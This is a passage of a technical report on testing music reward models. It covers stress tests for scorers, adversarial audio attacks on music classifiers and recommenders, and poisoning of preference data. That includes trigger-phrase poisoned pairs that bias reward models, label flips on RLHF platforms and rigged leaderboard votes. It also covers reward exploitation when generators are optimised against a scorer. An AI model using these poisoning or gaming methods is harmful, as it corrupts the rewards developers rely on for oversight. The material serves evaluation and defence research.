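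Zhu and colleagues treat the pitch and tempo results as a weakness, but this is debatable. Moving a whole clip up by a semitone leaves the melody and harmony intact, and many listeners wouldn't think it worse. If the shift is clean, a score near 50% may be correct. To test whether a scorer detects musical mistakes, the developer has to alter some notes relative to the others.

In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) used damaged music to test distributional distances, which compare a whole set of clips with a reference set. They changed the timing and pitch of more and more notes in MIDI files, which store notes instead of sound, then turned each version into audio with the same synthesizer, so the music got worse while the sound quality stayed the same. For the widely used Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), the rank correlation with the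 amount of damage, averaged over several encoders, was 0.91 for added noise but only 0.44 for wrong notes. Distances that used CLAP as the encoder were also relatively weak at detecting wrong notes. TuneJury uses CLAP alongside MERT, which did better, so this test would be worth running on TuneJury.

*Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (2025) tested its two reward models on damaged harmony. The researchers replaced a growing share of the chords in real accompaniments with random ones, keeping the timing of the chord changes. Both models gave lower scores as the share of random chords grew, though one was clearly more sensitive.

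### Length and order

TuneJury's score also depends on how long a clip is. When Kim and colleagues cut their eight clips to one second, the average score was −0.75. It rose to −0.65 at three seconds, −0.46 at five and −0.10 at ten. On a separate set of longer tracks, it peaked at around 45 seconds and then declined. Some of the rise may be legitimate, since listeners might also prefer ten seconds of music to one. But a generator that controls the length of its clips could gain reward just by making them longer, and best-of-N selection would favor clips near the highest-scoring length. Kim and colleagues advise comparing scores only between clips of the same length.

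Playing the clips backwards lowered the average score from −0.10 to −0.74. Reversal leaves the overall balance of frequencies unchanged, so TuneJury must respond to the order of events in some way. Kim and colleagues call this "musically meaningful temporal structure", which may be too generous. A reversed piano note swells and then stops abruptly, so a scorer could detect the strange attacks without using the melody or form.

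Shuffling longer passages is a better test of form, because each passage still sounds natural. The cuts can cause clicks, so the developer should make similar cuts in the unshuffled copy and rejoin the pieces in their original order. Audiobox can't pass this test if the passages match the ten-second blocks it scores, because it averages the block scores regardless of order.

A developer should also check whether the scorer detects a single bad passage. Kim and colleagues joined five 10-second clips and replaced the middle one with silence or noise. When they scored the result in 10-second windows, the score dropped to −1.05 over the silence and −4.08 over the noise, and stayed normal elsewhere.

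### The same notes on a different piano

Jonason and colleagues' generator outputs notes, which software must turn into sound before Audiobox can score them. The researchers took ten pieces from the training data and played each with five free sets of sampled piano sounds. The average enjoyment score was 5.35 with one set, 5.42 with another, and between 6.39 and 6.60 with the other three. The 1.25-point gap between the lowest and highest averages is large for this scorer, since the 11 professional recordings span only 1.64 points. With the best-scoring set, the ten pieces averaged higher than a live recording by the jazz pianist Hiromi Uehara (6.27).

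Listeners may well enjoy a better piano sound, so the score should respond to it to some extent. But this also gives the generator a shortcut, which is Zhang and colleagues' term for a feature that predicts the ratings in a scorer's training data, so that the scorer relies on it in place of quality. A generator that produces audio directly controls its own piano sound. If changing that sound adds more than a point to the score and writing a better melody adds a tenth of a point, training will mostly change the sound. The generator could end up using the same polished piano for every prompt, including prompts that ask for a worn upright in a bar. Jonason and colleagues used one fixed set of sounds throughout, so their generator could not use this shortcut.

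To measure the risk, a developer can render intact notes with the worst-scoring sounds and badly damaged notes with the best-scoring ones. If the damaged version scores higher, sound outweighs composition in the reward. The developer can then ask a few listeners whether they also prefer the damaged version.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a shortcut in SongEval's scorer without altering any audio. They trained a small classifier to tell pop from other music and found that its output had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.88 with the aesthetic scores on two genre-balanced sets of recordings. A developer could do the same with brightness, loudness or any other property that a generator can easily change. A strong correlation identifies a property to vary in a controlled test, though it doesn't prove that the scorer is wrong.

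### Extra tests for audio-language models

Some developers ask an audio-language model to rate music, and its rating can depend on the prompt or the wording of the question as well as the audio. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested five open models on 2,748 expert-rated clips.

The first test removed the audio. The correlation between the models' scores and the experts' quality ratings fell to between 0.01 and 0.05, so the models were getting little from the prompt alone. The second test swapped in a different generator's clip for the same prompt and checked whether each model's score followed the expert rating of the new clip or the old one. All five models' scores followed the new clip's rating for fit to the prompt, but only two clearly did so for quality.

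The models did worse when comparing two clips at once. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski presented 600 pairs in both orders, and the four smaller models chose the same position both times in 69–99% of pairs. One of them, Music Flamingo, chose the second clip almost every time. Qwen3-Omni, the largest model, chose the same position both times in 25% of pairs. Music Flamingo's correlation with the quality ratings also varied from 0.00 to 0.25 across three wordings of the instruction.

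### Measures that move the wrong way

The damage tests above are mostly designed to catch a scorer that fails to react. It is worse if the score improves as the material gets worse, and the clearest examples of this come from outside music reward models.

*ChartGenEval* (Lin, 2026) studied charts for rhythm games, the sequences of timed notes that a player hits along with a song. Lin decided in advance which measure should react to each kind of damage and which harmless changes that measure should ignore, then damaged human-made charts at three strengths. Seven measures passed on 80 songs set aside for the test.

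Two familiar measures did badly in separate tests on the 40 songs used for development. Perplexity measures how poorly, on average, a language model predicts each item in a sequence, and developers usually treat lower values as better. When Lin replaced the patterns in a chart with more common ones, perplexity fell by 37%, so the blander chart scored better. Self-similarity, which researchers sometimes use as a sign of structure, rose by 62% when Lin collapsed the chart into a repeating four-note loop. A music reward that included either measure could encourage the same blandness or repetition, although Lin tested charts rather than music.

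In *When Noise Lowers The Loss* (2026), Li, Liu and Wang inserted white noise into music and recorded the loss of MusicGen models, which also measures surprise. The loss jumped for about a tenth of a second and then dropped, because steady noise is easier to predict than music. With longer bursts of noise, the clip's average loss was lower than the clean version's. Shuffling the music in long segments barely changed the average loss. A developer who used low loss as a reward would therefore favor clips with long bursts of noise over clean ones.

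### Why passing is weak evidence

These tests can reveal weaknesses in a reward model, but they can't rule out weaknesses on inputs that no one thought to try. Kim and colleagues call their tests adversarial, but they didn't adapt any of the inputs to TuneJury's responses. At their sampling rate, a ten-second clip has 160,000 samples, so a few dozen test sounds cover almost none of the possible clips.

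An optimiser, by contrast, uses the score to decide what to try next. TuneJury's scores for pure tones rise with every step from 220 to 1760 Hz, the highest frequency in the published test. An optimiser would keep raising the pitch for as long as the score rose, and could combine the tone with changes nobody had listed. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that a reward model can withstand optimisation or the gradient-based searches an attacker could run. Zhu and colleagues warn that a metric's blind spots become targets once it is used as a reward. Hand-made tests find some of those blind spots cheaply, before the developer pays for a training run.

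A reward model that fails one of these tests may still be usable. A developer can keep the clip length or the piano sound constant, or reject silent passages with a simple volume check. A preference for damaged music is harder to work around and is a good reason to choose another reward model.

The table below is this report's own synthesis of these studies. No one has validated the tests as a set, and the thresholds are judgment calls. "Typical gap" means the median difference in score between two outputs of the untrained generator for the same prompt. Each test after the first row should use at least 100 clips or pairs.

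| Test | What to do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Edge cases | Score silence, several noises and tones from low to high, alongside at least 20 real clips | All score below every real clip |
| Sound damage | Add noise, clipping and MP3 compression at three or more strengths | Severe damage lowers the score in 90% of pairs, and mild damage doesn't reliably raise it |
| Musical damage | Alter the pitch and timing of more and more notes, using the same instrument sounds | The average falls at every step |
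| Order | Reverse clips, and shuffle passages against a copy with matching cuts | The original wins in 80% of pairs |
| Length | Cut the same tracks to every length the generator may produce | The average changes by less than the typical gap; otherwise fix the length |
| Harmless changes | Change the volume slightly or transpose cleanly | The score changes by less than the typical gap in 90% of pairs |
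| Instrument sounds | Compare intact notes on the worst-scoring sounds with badly damaged notes on the best | The intact notes win in 80% of pairs |
| Audio-language models only | Remove the audio, swap in another clip for the same prompt, reverse the order of pairs and reword the question | No useful accuracy without audio, scores follow the clip played, and 90% of choices survive reordering and rewording |

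## Deliberate attacks on music models and preference data

An attacker can keep changing a clip until the reward model gives it a higher score, or can corrupt the votes and labels used to train that model. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on a dedicated music reward model, so the risk to these models is inferred from attacks on related systems.

| What the attacker changes | What they might gain | Where researchers have demonstrated it |
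|---|---|---|
| A clip submitted for scoring | A place in a dataset, playlist or leaderboard | Music classifiers and one music recommender |
| Labels or pairs in a preference dataset | A reward model that favors a chosen sound or style | Models for text and images |
| Votes on a public comparison site | A higher rank, and influence over reward models trained on the votes | Simulations of a chatbot leaderboard |

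The difficulty of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. Someone who has the model's weights can calculate how each small change to the audio would affect the score. Someone who can only submit clips and read their scores has to work by trial and error, which takes many more attempts. An attacker with no access can prepare a clip against a similar public model and hope that it works on the real one. Kim and colleagues have released TuneJury's weights, so anyone attacking a filter built on it would start with full knowledge of the scorer.

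### Small changes that raise a score

Researchers usually describe an attack on submitted audio as an optimisation problem with a size limit. For a clip $x$, a prompt $c$ and a reward model $s$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; s(x+\delta,\,c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. An attacker with the weights can find a good $\delta$ by gradient steps. A developer runs a similar search in latent optimisation.

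A change found this way can work even when random noise of the same size does almost nothing. Suppose a score were a weighted sum of the 160,000 samples in a ten-second clip, with weights of equal size. The effects of random noise would mostly cancel out, so their total would grow only with the square root of the number of samples. An attacker could choose whether to raise or lower each sample so that all the effects add up, which would move the score about $\sqrt{160{,}000} = 400$ times as far as typical noise of the same amplitude. Real reward models are more complicated, but they also combine a very large number of inputs.

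For audio, the limit is often a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of $20\log_{10}(\|x\|/\|\delta\|)$ decibels, where $x$ is the music and $\delta$ is the change. At 20 decibels the change has a tenth of the music's amplitude, and at 40 it has a hundredth. Listeners may still notice the change at either level, because a loud passage can mask noise at nearby frequencies that would be obvious in a quiet one. Inverting the whole waveform sounds the same to nearly everyone, even though the change has twice the amplitude of the music.

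### Attacks on music analysis systems

Most of the evidence from music concerns systems that label or recommend recordings. *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) compares some of these systems to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' posture. A "horse" is a system that gets good results by relying on irrelevant cues. *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, also by Sturm, describes a system that identified seven rhythms with 88% accuracy. Each rhythm in its data tended to have its own tempo, and the system did no better than chance after slight changes of tempo.

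Sturm also describes a program that composed music at random and kept the pieces that a genre classifier, which was 82% accurate on ten genres, rated as perfect examples. The classifier assigned ten of these pieces to each genre with high confidence, but people in a listening test could not recognise any of the genres. This was essentially best-of-N selection with a classifier as the reward, ten years before *MusicRL*. Sturm offered such tests as a way to improve evaluation and did not try a defence.

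Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, used the weights of genre classifiers to calculate small changes to recordings. With the signal-to-noise ratio limited to 15 decibels, they reduced accuracy on a ten-genre collection from 49% to chance. A convolutional network trained on Latin music was harder to fool, with its accuracy falling from 63% to 41%. They could also make a classifier give the same recording almost any of the ten genre labels. The changes were audible but minor, and left the notes, rhythm and lyrics intact.

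As a defence, Kereliuk and colleagues trained new networks on attacked examples, but this barely helped. Against an attack that could make changes of practically any size, a fully connected network's accuracy was 3% with ordinary training and 6% with the defence, while the convolutional network scored 21% either way. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered music from 63% to about 55%. The full attack was too slow to run during training, so they used a quick one-step version instead, which may partly explain the poor result.

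In *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021) altered the waveform directly. Their most effective attack changed an instrument classifier's prediction on about 196 of 200 clips and cut its accuracy from 83.5% to 2.4%, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 39.5 decibels. White noise at a similar level lowered accuracy only to 78.5%, so most of the drop came from choosing the noise to fool the classifier.

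Prinz and colleagues then attacked a recommender from FM4 Soundpark, a website where artists uploaded their own music. For each song, it recommended the five closest songs according to its similarity measure. Measures like this tend to produce "hubs", songs that count as close to many others and so appear in too many recommendation lists, while about a third of the catalogue never appears. With faint changes averaging 39 decibels, they turned 40% of the 15,750 songs into hubs, each recommended more than 25 times, against an average of five. An artist would have a financial reason to do this on a site that pays by the play. But the attack assumed full knowledge of the recommender and its catalogue.

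A year later, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2022) tested a defence in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They rescaled the distances between songs so that two songs counted as close only if each was unusually near to the other. On 5,000 songs, the attack's success rate fell from 44.1% to between 0.4% and 5.7%, even though the new attacks took the defence into account. The attack that reached 5.7% did not limit how audible its changes were, and they averaged only 20 decibels quieter than the music. Hoedt and colleagues estimate that listeners hardly notice changes more than 40 decibels quieter than the music, and that changes less than 20 decibels quieter tend to be clearly audible.

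Even without an attack, rescaling reduced the share of songs that were never recommended, from 33% to 8%. However, it works only against attacks that exploit hubs. A music reward model usually scores each clip without comparing it to neighbours in a catalogue, so this defence does not carry over directly.

Newer systems remain vulnerable. *MAIA* (2025) reports successful attacks on both genre classification and cover song identification. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) found that music emotion recognition models designed to use features people can interpret were about as robust as models trained on attacked examples, and took less computing power. Such designs may therefore be an alternative to training on attacks.

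### Whether listeners hear the change

These attack studies relied heavily on SNR to judge how noticeable their changes were. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) checked this measure with 200 volunteers and 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. In one test, the volunteers heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one closer to the original. SNR's rank correlation with their judgments was only 0.26. The best existing measure, based on an early version of the MERT encoder, reached 0.44, and a model trained for the purpose reached 0.65.

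The result for SNR probably understates how well it works as a limit on faint noise. The altered clips included pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20%, which change the waveform in ways SNR was not meant to measure. The changes also imitated common types of attack and were not optimised to fool a particular model. However, people who hear an uploaded track rarely have the original to compare it with, so an attacker may be able to make larger changes unnoticed than a side-by-side test suggests.

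Liu and colleagues also trained a genre classifier on attacked examples, using their model to limit the size of the changes. Without any defence, the classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 3.5% under the worst of several attacks. Standard training on attacked examples raised the 3.5% to 33%, and the new method raised it to 46.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered music. This is much better than the result from 2015, but an attacker could still make the classifier wrong more than half the time.

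### Shared encoders as a common weakness

All six music scorers that Kim and colleagues compared use frozen encoders trained by other teams. In simplified form, such a scorer computes $s(x) = h(E(x))$, where $E$ is the encoder and $h$ is a small network trained on people's judgments. If an altered clip and a much better one have the same encoder output, every scorer that uses that encoder gives them the same score. Collecting more ratings to train $h$ can't fix this, because the encoder has already removed the difference between the clips. Since the encoder is public, an attacker can study it without access to the reward model.

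In the 2015 genre experiment, Kereliuk and colleagues calculated their changes against a neural network, but a separate classifier assigned the final labels using the network's internal features. The attack used no information about that classifier and still reduced its accuracy to chance. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026) showed that weaknesses in public CLAP encoders can carry over to audio systems built on them, but it did not test music-specific models.

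TuneJury uses both CLAP and MERT, so a clip that fools only CLAP might not raise its TuneJury score much. But a single altered clip might fool all three scorers built on MuQ, including any used as the held-out judge.

Researchers don't yet know how far an attacker could push a music reward model's score. Fooling a classifier only requires making some wrong label the most likely one, but passing a quality filter may require a large rise in the score, depending on the threshold. Nobody has measured how audible the necessary change to the audio would be, or tested whether it would survive the compression that music platforms apply to uploads.

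### False votes and flipped labels

Preference poisoning corrupts the reward model before anyone uses it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes flipping the labels on existing preference pairs from adding new pairs. The attacker might be a voter, a paid annotator or a company that handles the training. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) studies the last case. A compromised training platform flips labels on one chosen topic, and the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic.

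Flipping preference labels does more damage when the flips are targeted than when they are random. Suppose that 70% of listeners prefer clip A to clip B, and someone flips 10% of the labels at random. The share of labels favoring A falls to $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$, so the reward model still learns the right order, with a smaller gap between the scores. Random flips would have to reach 50% to erase the preference. But if jazz makes up 1% of the pairs, flipping all the jazz labels reverses everything the reward model learns from those pairs. The model's accuracy on a test set with the same mix of genres might fall by less than one percentage point.

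Attackers may also need fewer label flips than published attacks use. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the minimum number of flips needed to steer a reward model to a given target, and finds that existing attacks can often achieve the same effect with fewer.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from images. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned pairs that looked harmless and could be labeled honestly by annotators. The pairs were designed to make a reward model favor an unrequested feature whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, such as strawberries for "fruit" or eyeglasses for "old". With 2% of the training pairs poisoned, two reward models preferred images with the chosen feature in 88–100% of comparisons, up from 8–56%. The attack's success rate reached 96.9% in image generators tuned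 on the poisoned data.

Both DPO and GRPO were vulnerable. GRPO queries the corrupted reward model repeatedly, so it can amplify a small bias. However, it can only reinforce a feature that the generator already produces occasionally. Duan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get images into the annotation process and knew which encoder the developer used. A similar attack on a music generator might tie a word in the prompt to one instrument or style, but this remains untested.

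In a dataset the size of TuneJury's, 2% would be about 350 pairs. TuneJury's training data includes 571 pairs from Music Arena, where anyone can vote. When Kim and colleagues left those pairs out, overall accuracy fell only from 70.9% to 70.6%. False votes scattered across Music Arena would therefore probably have little effect on TuneJury's overall accuracy, though false votes concentrated on one style might do more harm.

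### Rigged public votes

Voting sites are also a target, because a high rank is good publicity. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on a site where people compare chatbots, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. A few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank. The researchers tried several defences and concluded that stronger ones were needed. A music site with only thousands of votes might be easier to rig, but that also depends on how closely matched the systems are.

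*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also demonstrated vote manipulation in simulation. Its researchers had told the Chatbot Arena team about the problem in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. Neither study shows that anyone has rigged the real site.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines what happens when a platform retrains its generator on the outputs users choose and some of those users choose maliciously. It argues that this is harder to detect than ordinary data poisoning because the effect builds up gradually and nobody tampers with the data directly.

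### Protecting preference data

One defence limits the damage that any single label can do. In a simplified version of DPO, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by $\beta v$, where $v$ is the difference between the numerical features of the two outputs. This shift stays the same throughout training, so a developer can calculate in advance which pairs would do the most damage if their labels were flipped. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove those pairs or give them less weight, without trying to identify which labels are false.

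They tested this on 160,000 text preference pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. When the flips hit the most influential pairs, removing those pairs cut the divergence between the tuned model and one trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack aimed at a particular outcome, removal left the divergence only 9% lower than keeping all the data and using the same penalty on large changes.

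The defence requires the developer to set an upper limit on the number of flips. If the limit is too low, the theoretical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence removes more good data than necessary. Yang and colleagues found that when there were few flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack. It may be particularly harmful for music, because it removes the pairs whose clips differ most, and listeners may have agreed most clearly about some of them.

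Suspicious voters are hard to detect because honest listeners disagree so much. A reward model like MusicRL's would match an honest voter's choices about 60% of the time and a random voter's 50% of the time. Even after 100 votes from one account, the standard error of that match rate is five percentage points, so the two kinds of voter are hard to tell apart. Someone who votes honestly except when one particular system appears would be even harder to detect.

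A developer can at least record where each vote came from, then retrain the reward model without each source in turn and compare the results by genre and type of prompt. This takes little compute for a model as small as TuneJury. A difference doesn't prove that a source is corrupt. When Kim and colleagues left out each of their four sources, accuracy on that source's own test pairs fell by between 3 and 9 points, though there was no sign that anyone had tampered with the data. The developer still needs listeners recruited independently of the suspect source to judge the pairs on which the two versions of the reward model disagree.

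## Optimising against the reward and measuring what gets worse

A reward model that passes hand-made tests may still fail once a generator optimises against it, and stronger optimisation makes failure more likely. In music, Kim and colleagues come closest to testing this at graded levels of optimisation. They used the same frozen reward model, TuneJury, for best-of-N selection, latent optimisation and expert iteration. They took prompts from the Song Describer Dataset, which pairs 706 music tracks with written descriptions, and used the tracks as the reference set for distributional distances. Because the generators differ between applications, the experiments can't isolate the effect of the optimisation method.

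### Choosing the best of several clips

For best-of-N selection, Kim and colleagues had each of four generators make 32 clips per prompt for 100 prompts. The table gives the average score of the clip that TuneJury ranked highest.

| Generator | Reward, N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 | CLAP score, N = 1 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-medium | 0.314 | 0.999 | 1.332 | 0.380 | 0.404 |
| MusicGen-large | 0.385 | 1.053 | 1.370 | 0.386 | 0.392 |
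| AudioLDM2-music | −0.815 | 0.241 | 0.425 | 0.264 | 0.297 |
| ACE-Step Turbo | −0.751 | 0.851 | 1.206 | 0.139 | 0.204 |

Adding candidates never lowers the highest score, so only the size of the reward gains is informative. If a generator's scores for one prompt follow a bell curve, going from one candidate to two raises the highest score by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and going from 16 to 32 raises it by 0.30. MusicGen-medium's gains shrank in about that proportion, from 0.26 for the first doubling to 0.14 for the last. ACE-Step's shrank much faster, from 0.83 to 0.14, probably because it makes many low-scoring clips and a few candidates are enough to avoid them.

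The Bradley–Terry formula converts MusicGen-medium's total gain of 1.02 into a predicted 73% chance that listeners would choose the best of 32 clips over a single clip, but nobody has tested this prediction. The CLAP score also rose for all four generators, though it is not independent of TuneJury. Some distributional distances rose and others fell.

Selection didn't make the music more uniform. Between N = 1 and N = 32, the average distance between the clips chosen for different prompts rose by 39% for AudioLDM2 and 66% for ACE-Step, and changed by no more than 10% for the two MusicGen models. Best-of-N selects clips for each prompt separately, so it has no obvious way to reduce variety across prompts. By the formula from Gao and colleagues, choosing the best of 32 gives a KL divergence of only 2.5.

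Ma and colleagues tested best-of-N selection more strictly, scoring the chosen clips with models that had not been used to choose them. MusicGen-small and Stable Audio Open Small each made ten clips for each of more than 2,000 prompts. CMI-RM then picked the best of three or the best of ten by averaging its musicality and prompt-fit scores. For MusicGen-small, Audiobox's enjoyment score rose from 6.05 for a single clip to 6.41 for the best of three and 6.65 for the best of ten. For Stable Audio Open Small, it rose from 5.57 to 5.73 and then only to 5.80. The musicality score from SongEval's scorer rose by 0.13 for MusicGen-small and by less than 0.04 for Stable Audio Open Small.

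This is consistent with the steady rise in TuneJury's scores. Kim and colleagues report the score they selected on, which has to go up, whereas a different scorer's ratings rise only as far as they agree with the selecting score. If both scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of $\rho$ among clips for the same prompt, a clip chosen at $k$ standard deviations above average on the first has an expected second score only $\rho k$ standard deviations above average. Scorers that agree well about different systems can still have a low $\rho$, because ranking clips from one generator is harder.

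A low correlation doesn't fully explain why Stable Audio Open Small levelled off, because on its own it would shrink every gain by the same factor. If scores follow a bell curve, going from three candidates to ten should add about 80% as much as going from one to three. Stable Audio Open Small's enjoyment score gained only 41% as much, compared with 67% for MusicGen-small. Perhaps its ten clips are too similar for selection to help much. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, noting that their own generators are larger and produce more varied candidates.

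Ma and colleagues also ran a listening test with 50 prompts and 300 comparisons. Listeners preferred MusicGen-small's best of ten to its best of three (p = 0.016), but their preference for the best of three over a single clip was not statistically clear (p = 0.10). For Stable Audio Open Small, neither comparison showed a clear preference. The one-sided p-value for its best of ten against its best of three was 0.89, so listeners leaned slightly towards the best of three. With at most 50 comparisons per pairing, the test could have missed modest improvements, but one clear result out of four is weak evidence that selection works.

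### Adjusting the starting noise

Latent optimisation can find clips that the generator would hardly ever produce by chance, because it follows the gradient of the score. Kim and colleagues used DITTO, which backpropagates that gradient through all eight steps the generator takes from noise to finished clip.

They tried this on TangoFlux, a general-purpose audio generator, and on Stable Audio Open Small. They measured distributional distance with MAD (MAUVE Audio Divergence), which Huang and colleagues introduced. MAD clusters clips by their MERT features and compares how the generated clips and the real tracks are distributed across the clusters. Zero means the two distributions match, and larger values mean they differ more.

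| Measure | TangoFlux before | TangoFlux after | Stable Audio Open Small before | Stable Audio Open Small after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.978 | 0.578 | 0.159 | 0.404 |
| MAD (lower is closer to real music) | 4.263 | 2.048 | 1.070 | 1.570 |
| CLAP score | 0.150 | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Prompts with a higher reward | – | 100 of 100 | – | 19 of 30 |

TangoFlux improved on all three measures. It started with an average reward close to TuneJury's score for silence (−1.05) and far from the reference music, so it had plenty of room for real improvement. Even after optimisation, its MAD was higher than Stable Audio Open Small's had been at the start. However, MAD and the CLAP score are not independent checks, because TuneJury is built on MERT and CLAP. An optimiser that changes those features to raise TuneJury's score could also improve the other two measures. A held-out judge with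 a different encoder, or a few listeners, would have shown whether the music had really improved.

Stable Audio Open Small gained 0.245 in reward while its MAD rose by 0.500 and its CLAP score fell by 0.007. Kim and colleagues call this the classic pattern of reward exploitation, but that overstates the evidence. The experiment had only 30 prompts because of memory limits, and the reward went up on 19 of them, which would happen by chance about one time in ten if the method did nothing. The fall in CLAP score is tiny, and Kim and colleagues report that MAD can move in the opposite direction with a different version of the sampling software.

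The two results still suggest that the generator's initial quality matters. A generator that often produces something close to noise can gain reward by sounding more like music. One that already makes plausible music has fewer easy improvements left, so more of its further gain may come from exploiting the scorer's errors.

### Training on the generator's own best clips

Expert iteration changes the generator itself. Kim and colleagues applied it to FluxAudio-S, a small flow-matching model with 120 million parameters. The generator made nine clips for each of the 100 prompts and trained only on the top 90 clips. The researchers varied the strength of the optimisation by changing the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

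| Learning rate | Reward (change) | MAD (change) | CLAP score | Prompts with a higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.262 | 1.758 | 0.092 | – |
| 0.000001 | −0.096 (+0.166) | 2.051 (+0.293) | 0.111 | 67 of 100 |
| 0.000005 | 0.107 (+0.369) | 2.041 (+0.284) | 0.120 | 73 of 100 |
| 0.00001 | 0.154 (+0.416) | 2.427 (+0.669) | 0.116 | 75 of 100 |

The middle rate raised the reward more than twice as much as the lowest rate did, with almost the same increase in distance. Doubling the rate again added only 0.047 to the reward and more than doubled the increase in distance. Kim and colleagues recommend the middle setting, though each result comes from a single run.

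The kept clips had an average reward of 0.728, about 0.99 above the generator's average. The lowest learning rate closed 17% of that gap, and the highest closed 42%. Each run used 5,000 steps with 16 clips per step, so the generator saw each of the 90 clips nearly 900 times, and memorising them could raise the reward by itself. The evaluation used the same 100 prompts as the training, so it didn't test whether the improvement would carry over to new ones.

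A higher MAD doesn't necessarily mean that any single clip sounds worse. A generator that made one excellent kind of piece for every prompt would also have a high MAD, because its output would be far from a varied collection of real music. The selection encourages some narrowing because it takes the best 90 clips overall. A prompt that tends to get high scores can contribute several clips while another contributes none.

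Kim and colleagues then repeated the whole cycle at the lowest learning rate, starting each round from the previous round's generator.

| Round | Average reward of the clips kept for training | Average reward after training | MAD after training | Prompts above the original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | −0.262 | 1.758 | – |
| 1 | 0.728 | −0.096 | 2.051 | 67 of 100 |
| 2 | 0.677 | −0.222 | 2.594 | 48 of 100 |
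| 3 | 0.577 | −0.427 | 2.736 | 41 of 100 |

After three rounds, the TuneJury reward was lower than before any training, and the distance had grown. This isn't reward hacking, because TuneJury was not scoring bad music highly. Kim and colleagues see the result as consistent with a trade-off built into the objective, but such a trade-off would have raised the reward as the distance grew.

Narrowing through self-training is a better explanation, and Kim and colleagues also propose it. Each round learns from 90 clips made by a generator that has already learned from 90 clips. The kept clips scored 0.99 above their generator's average in the first round and about 0.8 above it in the next two, so the later generators' scores varied less and there were fewer outstanding clips to learn from. The kept clips also contain small flaws, which the next generator can copy and add to. This could explain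 why training on clips with an average reward of 0.677 produced a generator with an average of −0.222. Nobody directly measured the variety of the music in each round, so the relative importance of narrowing and accumulated flaws is unknown.

### Expert iteration in a competition entry

*Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (Hsieh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at the ICME 2026 conference in which teams trained generators from scratch on the same 3,777 hours of music with the vocals removed. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* describes an entry that used TuneJury. Several members of the team behind that entry were also part of the TuneJury project.

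The team first labelled every training clip with its TuneJury score and gave the generator that score as an extra input, so that they could later request high-scoring music. For expert iteration, they generated about 630 clips and kept the best 64, giving the TuneJury and CLAP scores equal weight. They added five copies of each to the original set of about 535,000 clips, trained the generator for another 30,000 steps, and finished with 5,000 steps on those 64 clips alone. Finally, they trained it with a variant of DPO on 2,000 preference pairs labelled by CLAP score.

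| After each stage | Reward | FAD (lower is closer to real music) | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version of the same model | −0.392 | 0.600 | 0.230 |
| Training with scores as an input | 0.028 | 0.468 | 0.262 |
| Expert iteration | 0.524 | 0.432 | 0.290 |
| Change to how the model receives the score | 0.535 | 0.427 | 0.283 |
| Preference tuning | 0.533 | 0.424 | 0.285 |

Expert iteration raised the TuneJury reward by 0.496, the largest gain of any stage, while preference tuning lowered it by 0.002. The preference pairs were based on CLAP scores, so there was little reason to expect preference tuning to raise the TuneJury reward, but it raised the CLAP score by only 0.002.

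The figure for expert iteration probably overstates the gain. Every model after the public version generated music with a requested score of 5, although no training clip had scored above 2.76. In a separate test, the team varied the requested score on a model that had completed only the first stage. Its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.47 as the requested score went from 0 to 2, and its results deteriorated past 3. A suitable request therefore brought a first-stage model to within about 0.06 of the final one. After expert iteration and preference tuning, the reward varied by less than 0.05 across the whole range of requested scores. Much of the apparent gain may come from comparing expert iteration with a first-stage model run at a bad setting.

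The gain also did not repeat on another version of the model that received the score in a different way, where expert iteration and preference tuning together lowered the reward from 0.282 to 0.244. The team did not test 30,000 extra steps of ordinary training for comparison, so the additional steps may account for part of the original gain.

Unlike in the FluxAudio-S experiment with TuneJury, the music generated in this run moved closer to the reference music as the reward rose. One likely reason is that real recordings made up nearly all of the training mix during most of the expert-iteration stage. The two experiments measured distance differently, so the contrast is only suggestive.

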